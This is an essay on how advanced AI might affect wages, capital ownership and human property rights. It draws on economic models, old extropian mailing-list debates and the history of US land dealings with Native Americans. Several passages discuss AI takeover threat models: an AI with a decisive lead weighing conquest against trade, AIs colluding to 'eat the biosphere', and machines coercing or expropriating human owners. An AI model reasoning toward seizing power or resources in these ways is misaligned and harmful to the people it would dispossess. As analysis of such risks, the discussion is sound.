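Wages can collapse before machines can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy that combines many small tasks, some of which only people can do. Suppose people make up a fifth of the combined workforce of people and machines, but only a tenth of the work still needs people. Half of the people must then do work that machines can also do, and competition brings everyone's wage down to what a machine earns. If investors build enough machines to bring people's share of the workforce below a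 tenth, human labor becomes scarce again and wages rise.

Wages in this model therefore depend on how fast tasks are automated compared with how fast machines are built. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within five years and within twenty, and wages collapsed in both cases. When they simulated a burst of automation that left many hard tasks for people, wages collapsed and later recovered. Fixed supplies of minerals or other matter made the outlook for wages worse. The outlook improved if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest and judge. These jobs work much like the exclusively human services in Hanson's model.

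*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps labor's share of income above zero by assuming that people will keep doing physical tasks however much computing power there is. Restrepo assumes instead that computers will control machines that can do physical work. Which is right depends on robotics, and labor's share would last only if people permanently stayed ahead of machines at physical tasks.

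In the near term, some workers could be in Hanson's first phase while others are in his second. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers whom AI can replace separately from those who build AI or work alongside it. In the model, the price of AI sets the wages of replaceable workers, so their wages fall as AI improves, even if few of them have lost their jobs. The other workers' wages grow faster than the economy.

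*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, explores what might happen in the United States by 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Compared with what they would have been without AI, output is 32 percent higher, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower, and wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

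Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent in this scenario. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 60 percent, workers as a whole earn about as much as they would have without AI, and nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to the scenario, and they leave out rapid progress in robotics. They expect wages to rise in the long run because investors can keep building capital and some tasks still require people. Both conditions also hold in Hanson's first phase, so this forecast doesn't conflict with his prediction for the second phase.

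### Who would own enough to live on

Hanson advised people to prepare by owning more than their ability to work. In 1994, he recommended mutual funds, real estate and, for anyone who couldn't diversify, more saving. He also wanted people to be able to trade part of their future wages for shares. These measures work only if people can keep their capital, which his later comparison of humans with retirees also assumes.

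Suppose a student sells a fifth of her future wages for $200,000 of shares. If wages collapse, the buyer loses most of the investment and she keeps the shares. But investors who expect a collapse will offer her far less, so she has to sell before they come to expect one. If the buyer is a fund that belongs to other workers, the loss falls on them. Selling future wages this way can protect a whole population only if the funds also own assets that gain value when wages collapse, such as the firms that lend to uploads.

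He also saw practical obstacles. Tax laws encourage people to put much of their wealth into a single house. Other people might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix the mistake.

If voters insisted on action, Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, with the money going to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads. He noted the awkward fact that the typical copy would be poorer than the humans who received the money. He also doubted that governments would be good at identifying the losers.

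Hughes wanted much more redistribution, including a basic income for everyone. He was also willing to limit copying and to regulate uploads' pay and hours. Hanson replied that such rules would be hard to enforce. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. A business that needs 10,000 workers would have to pay them $1 million a year, but an owner who was an upload could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, and none of them would complain. The authorities might have to inspect every computer capable of running an upload, and every country would have to take part. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance. Even the legal wage would be far below what a human needs to live on, so enforcing it wouldn't bring back human jobs.

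Hanson also pressed Hughes to say who counted as poor. An upload might earn $2 a year and need $1, while a human might have $5,000 and need $10,000. The upload has less money but can meet its needs, while the human can't. Hughes answered that money should go from rich to poor, whatever they were made of, and that he didn't need to settle such cases before favoring a roughly equal society.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine how taxes might change as wages shrink. Governments now depend heavily on taxing labor income, and they would lose that revenue as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood would first shift to taxing consumption. If AI systems later used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on AI capital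 is about 4 percent a year, equal to a common estimate of how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption later. A higher rate would give people more at first but slow the growth of the capital that supported them.

Korinek and Lockwood discuss ways to prepare, including public investment funds and "Universal Basic Capital", which would spread ownership of AI companies broadly. Hughes had asked Hanson whether his plan included giving mutual fund shares to everyone, in poor countries as well as rich ones, and said he would welcome that.

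Without such a measure, Hanson's remedies would not reach the people who most needed them. Hughes reminded him of the billions who live on a few dollars a day. They have little to invest while wages are still high, and they couldn't save once wages fell. Young people who started work after that would also have little to invest unless they inherited something.

Ownership may also become more concentrated. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell describes capital passing increasingly to heirs. Capital has usually earned 20 to 40 percent of national income in developed countries, so people who own none can still share in the rest through wages. If capital earned 99 percent, wages would make up only the remaining 1 percent.

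## Whether a superhuman AI would still need the wider economy

Hanson's forecasts about wages and capital assume that capable machines stay in an economy, where they borrow, hire and compete. Den Otter expected a superintelligence to leave the economy and make whatever it needed, while Sandberg expected it to hire others. Members of the list had already made similar arguments in 1996 about people who owned a machine that could make almost anything.

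### A factory in every home

That September, Dan Clemmensen told the list that molecular nanotechnology (machines that build objects atom by atom) would end most trade in goods. In *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, Clemmensen (1996) reasoned that anyone with such a machine would need only a design, some matter and some energy. Making an item at home would cost less than shipping it from a central factory, so people could leave the economy and still live lavishly. He expected the energy, construction, manufacturing, farming and goods transport industries to disappear.

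Hanson answered that cheap production isn't what drives an economy, because firms also have to invent products, retool for them and sell them. He estimated that production, including labor, took only about 15 percent of US output. He compared dropping out of the wider economy to becoming a mountain man. That wasn't a bad life by historical standards, now that mountain men could afford factory-made guns and flashlights, but it might be a very poor one compared with staying in. He also warned that people who dropped out might lose their property if their weapons fell far behind everyone else's.

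Clemmensen admitted that his view of transport costs was a gut feeling. A week into the argument, Lyle Burkhead tried to settle it with what he called the Gradient Theorem. In *SCI and ECON Nanotech*, Burkhead (1996) compared households that owned these "genie machines" to early feudal estates, which grew their own food and made their own clothes and tools. He thought such an economy would drift back toward trade if the machines had four limits:

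1. They use energy.
2. They take time, and some tasks take longer than others.
3. Retooling or reprogramming them costs something, and the cost varies with the job.
4. They need some skill and effort from the user, and some tasks need more than others.

Owners would then become good at some tasks and neglect the rest. They would sell what they did well, buy what they did badly, and specialize further. Burkhead's computer could in principle produce a word processor, but he preferred to buy one rather than write and debug his own.

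Burkhead conceded that trade would end if the machines needed no skill or effort, since everyone would then be an expert at everything. A superintelligence might come close to that, because a program that has learned to make chairs can run on every machine, while a person takes years to learn a craft and can't copy the skill to someone else.

Retooling would still take time. Suppose a machine needs 10 hours to set up for a new kind of chair and 1 hour to make each one. A household that wants a single chair uses 11 hours of machine time, while a specialist that makes a thousand uses about 1.01 hours per chair. The household should buy its chair unless delivery costs more than running the machine for about 10 hours. If better software cuts the setup to 1 hour, the household should make its own once delivery costs more than running the machine for about 1 hour.

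Clemmensen expected setup to become cheap and delivery to stay expensive, because transport needs vehicles, land and energy. Burkhead expected some owners to specialize in delivery and make it cheap too. Neither gave figures. Clemmensen accepted that the theorem applied to information, so he thought the economy would shrink to trade in designs and other knowledge, with many designers giving their work away. Burkhead was willing to assume superintelligence and self-copying software, but insisted that "you will still be in an economy".

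In a message that Clemmensen quoted in full, Hanson listed the conditions needed for most people to live off their own plots. They would need a machine that could turn ordinary matter into feedstock, retool itself, and replace itself before it wore out. Each owner would also need an acre or so of land and cheap protection for it. Free designs would have to be nearly as good as private ones, and home production nearly as efficient as distant specialized factories. Hanson had little doubt that such a machine would eventually be possible, but he doubted that all the other conditions would hold at the same time.

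Clemmensen agreed that it was unlikely, because he expected superintelligence to arrive first. In his last reply to Burkhead, he predicted that the old economy would collapse and that a new one would arise if more than one intelligent being was left. The superintelligence den Otter described would want to make sure that only one was left.

### Trade between the stars

Three years later, Bradbury reached a similar conclusion about superintelligences. Bradbury assumed that they would all have nanotechnology and that moving matter between stars would cost too much, so they could sell each other only designs sent as signals. But a distant buyer could probably work out a design on its own, and no galactic patent law would stop it from copying one. That left a possible market in news and gossip, in which the minds that relayed the signals would take a share of the payment.

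In a later post, Bradbury argued that delay would make trade even less useful to a superintelligence. He imagined one asking the others for a device that works at 0.3 kelvin, then waiting years to hear that the 0.2 kelvin version works better and costs 500 trade units. The superintelligence would therefore ask only about problems that would take it many years to solve alone. He thought delay and shrinking markets turned comparative advantage into "a no-op", a computer instruction that does nothing. As an example, he said that somebody in 1999 surely had a comparative advantage in making flint spearheads, but he hadn't noticed that person selling shares alongside Amazon.

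Bradbury left open the possibility that a superintelligence might spend a long time on one hard problem and sell the answer cheaply to more than a hundred billion others. If the problem took a century of computing, the price to each of a hundred billion buyers would have to cover only about a thirtieth of a second of it. Without patents, though, the first buyers could pass the answer on.

None of this gives machines on Earth much reason to stop trading with one another. A signal takes about 0.13 seconds to travel to the far side of the planet and back. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, that would feel like a day and a half, roughly as long as people wait for a parcel. Even Bradbury's distant minds, which might have very little to sell each other, would still need rules about who owns what. In the post that opened the thread, Bradbury expected them to negotiate contracts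 over the galaxy's raw materials, because changing the course of anything as heavy as a star takes so many resources.

### Dreams of Autarky

Hanson (1999) made his general case against self-sufficiency in *Dreams of Autarky* on 9 September 1999, two weeks after Bradbury's posts. He told the list that many of its members' favorite hopes assumed an unusual degree of independence. He thought people found this natural because human cells make most of what they need, and until a few centuries ago most people lived in small groups that did the same. The worldwide division of labor is so recent, he argued, that people tend to forget how much they depend on it.

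In the revised version of 2001, Hanson discussed six such hopes.

| Hope | What would become independent | Why Hanson doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Genie nanotech | A small factory that makes most goods, including copies of itself | One device would have to automate all of manufacturing, including quality control and waste |
| Space colonies soon | A settlement that imports almost no matter from Earth | Colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier, and hardly anyone wants those |
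| Human-level AI | A program with enough common sense to work in any setting | Using narrow software and leaving the rest to people had usually been cheaper |
| Local singularity | A small group whose technology improves without help from outside | No known technology has worked this way |
| Crypto credentials | A separate digital identity for each relationship | Employers want to know more, and a small leak can connect the identities |
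| Private law | Pairs of people who choose the law between them | Their dealings also depend on the law that covers everyone else |

He used nanotechnology as an example. Manufacturing accounted for about 15 percent of output, and its physical equipment for about 5 percent. Control over atoms was expected to directly make only the equipment cheap. Making the rest cheap would require AI far beyond anything available in 2001. For the local singularity, he used the example of computer chips. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem, while a group working alone would have to fund all of the work itself.

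Hanson conceded that a high degree of self-sufficiency is physically possible, but he questioned whether anyone would choose it. Small isolated groups were becoming more capable, he argued, but so were small groups that traded, and those remained far ahead. An isolated lab that became ten times as productive would still be worse off for its isolation if labs that shared parts and ideas had made the same gain.

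This is a good argument against leaving an economy of rough equals, but it has less force if one member becomes so capable that the others can add little to what it does. A group that plans to take over also does not need to leave the economy first, since it can buy from everyone else until the day it acts.

Hanson's forecast about AI has held up poorly. He thought that software, taken together, might become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for human in conversation. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) describes AI systems that write fluent prose, prove long-open mathematical results and have largely taken over coding from researchers at the leading AI companies. These systems are general, but each of them depends on chips and electricity that thousands of firms help to supply.

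### The list replies

David Blenkinsop objected the next day that interdependence doesn't show that a technology is far off. He imagined someone a century earlier predicting that armies wouldn't get radio for a long time, because an empire with radio might conquer the world and ruin its interdependence. Blenkinsop thought the arrival of nanofactories depended on how hard they were to build and debug. He also saw military coups, in which a few people seize the connections that control an army and then try to control the economy, as a precedent for a local singularity.

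The precedent of coups exposes a gap in Hanson's argument, because coup leaders take command of what other people produce without becoming self-sufficient. Hanson replied that people have long feared coups and so watch for them, whereas those who feared a local singularity believed that few people would notice a sudden technical advance or be able to stop it. He still found it hard to take seriously the idea that a small lab could take over the world.

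Yudkowsky mostly agreed about the lab. He thought a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large corporation, and more likely a large country. He made an exception for a small lab that developed nanotechnology after AI had learned to do part of the design work. The exception matters for later versions of the dispute because a group needs to be large mainly to have enough specialists, and AI could replace them.

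Yudkowsky added that even crude nanotechnology could be enough to conquer most countries if it could set off small explosions in precisely chosen places. Hanson accepted the point about size, and the revised essay mentions a small country or large corporation. He compared the rest of Yudkowsky's argument to the schemes of Pinky and the Brain, two cartoon mice who fail to take over the world in every episode.

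In July 2000, Chris Hibbert suggested that Hanson had underplayed how much people rely on one another for inventions and discoveries, as well as for goods. Hibbert thought this made it unlikely that anyone would get far enough ahead to take over before others caught up. Hanson thought this argument was reasonably strong, but weaker than the one about goods. He didn't say why, but one reason may be that a group can read what others publish without publishing anything itself, whereas it can't use their steel without getting it from them.

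### Swallowing the supply chain

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the subject again in November 2008, in a debate on their shared blog about how suddenly AI might change the world. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky argued that a group can pull ahead only through what it makes for itself. A company might use its software to write better software, but it would still buy chips from Intel and power from a utility, and its advances would not make the chips or power better or cheaper. A group with advanced nanotechnology could build its own solar cells and use whatever matter was nearby. Each improvement would then help it make everything else. Yudkowsky called this swallowing the supply chain.

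Yudkowsky didn't expect factories to become self-sufficient all at once. A factory might make 25, 50, 90 or even 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside. If the supplier delivers a thousand chips a year, the owner can build at most a thousand new factories a year, however quickly the existing ones make everything else. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that many countries might advance through these stages together, mainly because design and debugging would stay difficult after manufacturing became easy. But he thought that races would become less stable as each competitor made more for itself, since a small lead could grow before anyone else responded.

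Hanson republished parts of *Dreams of Autarky* the same day. In the comments, he distinguished automation from local production. He argued that factories could run without workers and still depend on one another, if each group automated one part of the work and shipped what it made to the others. He had already treated the two as different stages in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a 2003 draft. In that draft, general-purpose plants replace most specialized ones but still serve many customers, and a factory close to every user comes later, once production designs are almost fully automated.

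Yudkowsky offered computing as a counterexample to Hanson's view. Although sending data costs almost nothing, a typical computer did its hard calculations on its own processors instead of sending them to a distant specialist. Hanson replied that each industry had adapted to its circumstances and that nobody knew how those would change. Computing has since become more like what Hanson described, because people now send their questions to AI models that run on specialized chips in distant data centers.

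Two days later, in *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson argued that fear can also drive groups toward self-sufficiency. Every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can treat its arrival as a war and refuse to share it. Once a large group does so, the others may have to follow. He hoped that firms making uploads would seek ordinary profits and let themselves depend on one another, each expecting the others to do the same.

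Yudkowsky answered that it depends on the technology whether they have this choice, and described three possibilities:

- **Smooth progress:** nobody can dominate, even if nobody shares.
- **Steep progress:** one group pulls ahead if nobody shares, but no group controls more than a small part of the progress if everyone does.
- **Cliffs:** even if everyone shares, somebody eventually makes a discovery that allows it to take over. Alternatively, a group stops sharing, follows what the others publish, and adds private advances of its own.

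Sharing decides the outcome only if progress is steep, so Hanson's hope matters only in that case. Yudkowsky thought that progress in nanotechnology would probably be steep and that progress in AI would include sudden jumps.

In an earlier comment on the same post, Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that had just gained a decisive lead and didn't care about people. Sharing technology and trading might be worth 10 units to it, and taking over the universe 1,000. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but said Yudkowsky still had to show why AI would be so unlike earlier technologies. Yudkowsky repeated the comparison between trade and takeover the next day in *Singletons Rule OK*, adding the condition that the AI hadn't already bound itself by some treaty.

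The figure of 1,000 assumes that the AI can keep running after it wins. If it couldn't make chips, and a fifth of its chips failed every year, about a tenth would be left after ten years. Such an AI would gain little by destroying the people who make chips. It might still gain by forcing them to work, so needing people doesn't mean it would pay them.

### An economy without people in it

Hanson's case for interdependence requires specialists, but they don't have to be human, so AIs could depend heavily on one another without depending on people. Yudkowsky argued along these lines in a comment under *Total Nano Domination*. He wrote that AI projects might find it hard to trade improvements because their designs had so little in common, and that applying those improvements to human brains would be harder still. Even if the projects did trade and kept pace with one another, he added, they might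 reach a compromise among themselves and "eat the biosphere".

Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, researchers at the institute Forethought, use "industrial explosion" to mean rapid growth in which AI and robots build more of themselves. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they divide it into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, autonomous replicators, meaning robots and factories that can build more robots and factories, take over the work. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, the technology Clemmensen had in mind.

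As long as AI acts by directing human workers, it needs both people and an economy. For instance, an AI might coach an unskilled builder by phone because it has no hands. Once robots can run the mines, power stations and chip plants, the machines still need one another's work but not people's. A single owner might be able to do without other producers only with atomically precise manufacturing, and even then the retooling costs Burkhead describes could make trade worthwhile.

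In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the AI testing organization METR, proposed a milestone at which a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. Her definition applies to the population as a whole, which could consist of millions of specialized machines that trade constantly, so she could be right about the date without Hanson being wrong about autarky.

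The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks AIs may never stop needing humans. In an interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra asks what AIs would have to do if a plague killed everyone. They would need to keep the power plants running and repair whatever broke. To expand, they would also need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. She and Lee discuss how much of this relies on tacit knowledge, which workers have but can't easily put into words. More had appealed to tacit knowledge in 1991 to argue that central planners would fail. Such knowledge protects people's place in the economy only as long as machines can't acquire it by watching and practicing.

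### How soon industry could supply itself

Robots are still a long way from running those mines and plants. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) found that output was doubling every six months from a tiny base, and that most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the machines couldn't do much useful work.

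Denain and Rivière then asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere. Most parts are plentiful, but the precision gears that slow a motor down and increase its force are scarce. A humanoid needs about six planetary gearboxes, and the world makes about 3 million a year, which limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if every gearbox is used for humanoids. This shortage is similar to Yudkowsky's missing chip, but gears are easier to make than chips, so the limit should rise. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

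By their figures, such an industry would also employ few people directly. They estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 workers to build and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run. Even 160,000 workers would be only about one in 50,000 people worldwide. That total excludes everyone who makes the parts, mines the metals or grows the workers' food. Still, an AI could depend on some people for years without needing the work of most others.

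Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, which could greatly shorten the later stages. At a steady 10 million a year, building a billion robots would take a century. If production doubled every year from that level, the billionth robot would be built in the seventh year. A self-sufficient population of AIs might need far fewer, since it would have to run only the industries that sustained it.

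Using standard data on US industry, Binder estimates that an economy run entirely by machines would double in about a year. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, along with the limits that natural resources would set. Growing a thousandfold would take ten years at the first rate and ten weeks at the second. Both estimates describe growth after full automation, so they don't show how long AI will continue to need human workers before then.

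## Whether property survives when its owners lose bargaining power

Once machines can run the mines and power stations themselves, nobody will need to pay people for work. In Hanson's later era, people live on what they own instead. But they would be unable to defend their property by force, and Chalmers thought an AI that much stronger than humans might have little reason to respect human law. Hanson's side has to explain why people would keep their property when nobody needs their work and they cannot resist having it taken.

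### Dividing what a deal adds

Economists often describe a negotiation with a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Each side gets its outside option, which is what it would have without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose an AI and a person could produce 100 units of goods by cooperating, or 20 each by working alone. The deal adds 60, so each gets 20 plus 30, or 50.

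Now suppose the AI improves until it can make 90 units alone, while the person, priced out of land and materials, can make only 2. The deal adds 8. She gets half of that on top of her 2, so she ends up with 6 and the AI with 94. Her income has fallen because the AI would lose little by walking away, not because she bargains badly, since Nash's rule assumes that both sides bargain equally well.

What happens to her if the total grows too depends on how much of the growth the AI could achieve without her.

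| Total with a deal | AI alone | Person alone | Deal adds | Person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 100 | 90 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 2 | 908 | 456 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2 | 98 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

She does very well if the growth depends on her, for instance if she owns the only deposit of a mineral that the AI needs. If the AI can make 900 units alone, she gets slightly more than she did when the two were equals, though a much smaller share. If it can make 990 alone, she gets none of the growth.

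Hanson could reply that retired people don't negotiate their incomes every year. A woman who owns 5 percent of a company gets 5 percent of its dividends whether or not the company needs her. If she owned 5 percent of the economy in the last row, she would receive 50 units instead of 6. But the AI would then gain 44 units a year by canceling her shares and bargaining with her again. Her shares make up for her weak bargaining position only while nobody can take them away.

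### Promises made before power shifts

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between countries. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree about who would win should both prefer a settlement. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they might fight anyway. They may hide how strong or determined they are to get better terms, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal that both would like, which is called a commitment problem.

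Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated meetings don't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate, so Tit-for-Tat, the strategy More cited in 1991, can't work.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose one side is weak now but will soon be strong. To avoid an attack today, it has to promise the other side concessions for years to come. Once it is strong, it will do better by breaking that promise. The other side can foresee this, so it may fight while it still has the advantage.

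Suppose people and machines share an economy that yields 100 units a year for ten years. People could try to take full control of it now, with a 60 percent chance of success. The winner would keep everything, but the fight would destroy a fifth of each year's output. Fighting would yield 480 units on average for people and 320 for the machines. Both would do better to split every year's output equally, which would give each 500.

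But if people's chance of winning will drop to 5 percent within a year, fighting will then be worth only 36 units to them. The machines could keep the peace for the last nine years by giving them that much. Even if the machines also handed over all of the first year's output, people would get only 136 units by waiting. They would do better to attack at once, although this would destroy 200 units that the two sides could have shared.

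People have less reason to fight immediately if their chance of winning falls by only 5 percentage points a year. The machines could then prevent a war by paying people 84 units in the first year and 8 less each year after that, down to 12 in the tenth. Hanson and Sandberg both hoped that change would be gradual. In this example gradual change prevents the war, but people still lose most of their income, and they would not gain by resisting in any year.

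The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to governments and argues that commitment problems add to the risk of a preemptive war before one country builds superintelligence. The side that is growing stronger may be willing to bind itself. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once one of them dominates. Machines might be able to solve this problem in ways governments can't, such as by letting people inspect their code or by building the promise into every successor. People would need a way to check that the code they inspected was the code that ran.

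Hanson's best answer is that most owners, unlike the gunslingers, have a sheriff. An insurance company that sells a woman an annuity at 60 may be far more powerful than she is at 90, when she can no longer work or manage her affairs. It still pays her because a court would force it to. The shift in power between the woman and the company doesn't matter as long as the court is stronger than both.

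In Hanson's later era, though, machines would do most of the enforcing. The annuity would be safe only if the machines that run the courts have their own reasons to protect human owners, such as avoiding a precedent for robbing one another.

### When settlers bought land and when they took it

Lermen and his readers disagreed about whether colonists mostly traded with Native Americans or robbed them. The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) had already tried to explain why settlers did one or the other in *Raid or Trade?*. They assumed that each side compared what it could get by fighting with what it could get by negotiating. Neither side will accept a deal worth less than what it expects to get from a fight. Since fighting wastes lives and property, a deal can usually leave both better off.

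Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 100 to a tribe. The settlers have a 70 percent chance of winning a fight, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is worth 60 to the settlers and 20 to the tribe. A deal saves the 20 that the fight would waste, and they divide the land's value 70 to 30 by Nash's rule. If the negotiations use up 12 of that 20, they still do better to negotiate.

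If a federal army does the settlers' fighting at the taxpayers' expense, fighting is worth 70 to the settlers, and a deal saves the two sides only 10. That no longer covers the cost of negotiating, so they fight. The country as a whole loses as much as before, but the settlers who choose to fight no longer pay for it.

Anderson and McChesney tested the idea by comparing the numbers of treaties and battles over time. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the country's founding until about 1830. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the turning point around 1840. Over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War battles increased and treaties stopped.

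At first, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or call out a local militia. The Mexican War of the 1840s gave the United States a standing army, whose officers could win promotion through battle. Anderson and McChesney estimated that this army led to almost 12 more battles a year, after allowing for population and newly settled land. They attributed about 25 more a year to the army's growth before and during the Civil War. They also thought negotiation became harder in the West, where many tribes were nomadic and some had no leader who could commit all their warriors to a treaty.

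The government may have enlarged the army because it expected more fighting with tribes, so the larger army may not have caused all of the increase in fighting. This is less of a problem for the army it raised in the 1840s to fight Mexico. The same decades also brought railroads and millions of new settlers, which made land more valuable and tribes easier to defeat.

The study supports Hanson's side in one respect. For about half a century, settlers and their government mostly bought land from people they regarded as inferiors, because war was expensive. George Washington wrote in 1783 that Native American land "can be had by purchase at less expense" than by war. But this restraint lasted only while the people deciding whether to go to war had to fight it or pay for it themselves. If robots did the fighting, their owners would not risk their own lives, and they might make others pay for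 the war.

### Cheap land without a battle

Native Americans lost a great deal even while the treaties held. Kades (2000), in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, accepts that the United States took little land directly by force, but rejects the choice between raid and trade because officials combined payment with bluff, fraud and threats to get land as cheaply as possible. Tribes typically received two cents an acre or less when the government's minimum resale price was two dollars. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, likewise concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid.

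Force only partly explains the low prices. The law also barred private citizens from buying land directly from tribes, a rule the Supreme Court upheld in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* in 1823. Kades illustrates its effect with two buyers and two tracts of land, which the buyers can resell for $3 an acre. If they agree not to compete, each buys one tract at two cents an acre and makes $2.98 an acre. If they bid against each other, each pays $1 an acre and makes $2. But if only one keeps the agreement, the other gets both tracts and makes $2 an acre on each, so both are tempted to break it. The law removed this temptation by making the government the only buyer.

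In this example, competition between buyers is worth 98 cents an acre to the sellers, without making them any stronger. Similarly, if thousands of machines bid for a field, its human owner could get close to its full value without being able to threaten anyone. If the machines formed a single buyer, or passed a law against bidding, she might get almost nothing. Hanson hopes that people and machines will share a body of law, and that law would protect her better if it also stopped buyers from conspiring.

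A stronger party can also weaken the other side's outside option before the talks begin. Kades describes how settlement spread disease and drove off the game that tribes hunted, which made it harder for them to refuse an offer. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, turn this into a game with four steps:

1. The settlers choose how much violence or other coercion to use.
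2. The Indigenous group chooses how strongly to resist.
3. The settlers offer a payment for the land.
4. The group accepts, or the two sides go to war.

They find that the settlers use coercion to lower the payment, even without a war. The same can happen under Nash's rule. Suppose the AI and the person each have an outside option of 20, and the AI can spend 3 units to reduce the person's option to 2. Her income falls from 50 to 41, while the AI's rises from 50 to 59, a net gain of 6 after the 3 units it spent. An observer who saw only the final contract would see a voluntary trade.

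Outside help can also favor the owners. In the model, when activists make resistance easier, the settlers use less violence and pay more. Machines that did business with people might help them resist in the same way, much as Hanson expected friendships to protect tall people.

In the same model, settlers are less likely to seize the property of an Indigenous group that depends more on their economy, because they can offer the group less and it will still accept. People who relied on machines for food and electricity might be safe from violence for the same reason, but they would get less for their property.

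### Weak owners who kept their property

Some owners with little bargaining power still managed to hold land. In the late 1830s, officials pressed Native American communities in Michigan to move west of the Mississippi. Most refused, and only 651 of about 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with money saved from treaty payments.

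The Cherokee in Georgia had productive farms and their own government, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Settlers had found gold there. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed away the territory over their government's objections, and the army then marched most of the nation to what is now Oklahoma.

The Michigan communities probably kept their land because settlers wanted it less. This resembles Bradbury's argument that a superintelligence might not bother with the atoms in people's bodies. That reasoning offers little reassurance to people who own things that would become more valuable as machines multiply, such as land and sunlight. The land bought at public sales fits Hanson's argument better, because its owners held it under the same law as the settlers around them.

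Hanson relied on a more familiar case, pensioners. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, its retired workers had no labor left to withhold. The settlement cut most of their monthly checks by 4.5 percent and ended the yearly increases for inflation, while some bondholders lost more than half of what the city owed them. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their basic pensions in full.

The retirees did well partly because they had other kinds of power. They voted on the settlement, Michigan's constitution promised to protect public pensions, and the state government and several foundations contributed hundreds of millions of dollars to limit the cuts. Many voters were related to a pensioner or expected a pension themselves. Machines might have none of these reasons to help human retirees. The case supports Hanson's view that people can keep their income after they stop working, but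 it gives less support to his view that they could keep it without votes or sympathetic allies.

Small countries sometimes survive next to much stronger ones. Iraq overran Kuwait in August 1990 and declared it part of Iraq, but a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out early the next year. Kuwait could not have done this alone. Other governments didn't want Iraq to control Kuwait's oil, and many feared what would follow if a country could abolish its neighbor. That fear makes the episode good evidence for the precedent argument.

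Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and occupied it until 1999. The precedent was much the same, but the strongest governments valued good relations with Indonesia and had less to gain by intervening. Strong parties seem more likely to defend a weak owner when they also stand to gain from it. People who hoped that one group of machines would protect them from another would need to give that group something to gain by doing so.

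### Taxes, inflation and rewritten law

Weak owners can also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. In 1790 Congress allowed the purchase of Native American land only by treaty, treating the tribes as sovereign nations. In 1831 the Supreme Court described the Cherokee as a "domestic dependent nation", and in 1871 Congress ended treaty-making through a provision in a spending bill. The tribes had no say in these changes, and Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924.

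Sometimes the stronger side failed to complete a deal. In 1851 more than a hundred nations in California signed treaties giving up about 66 million acres in return for keeping 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and hid them, and the nations lost both the land they had agreed to give up and the land they were supposed to keep. In the same year, the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1.4 million, and the federal government then failed to pay as agreed. This is the simplest form of Powell's commitment problem, because the Sioux had little left to bargain with once they had handed over the land.

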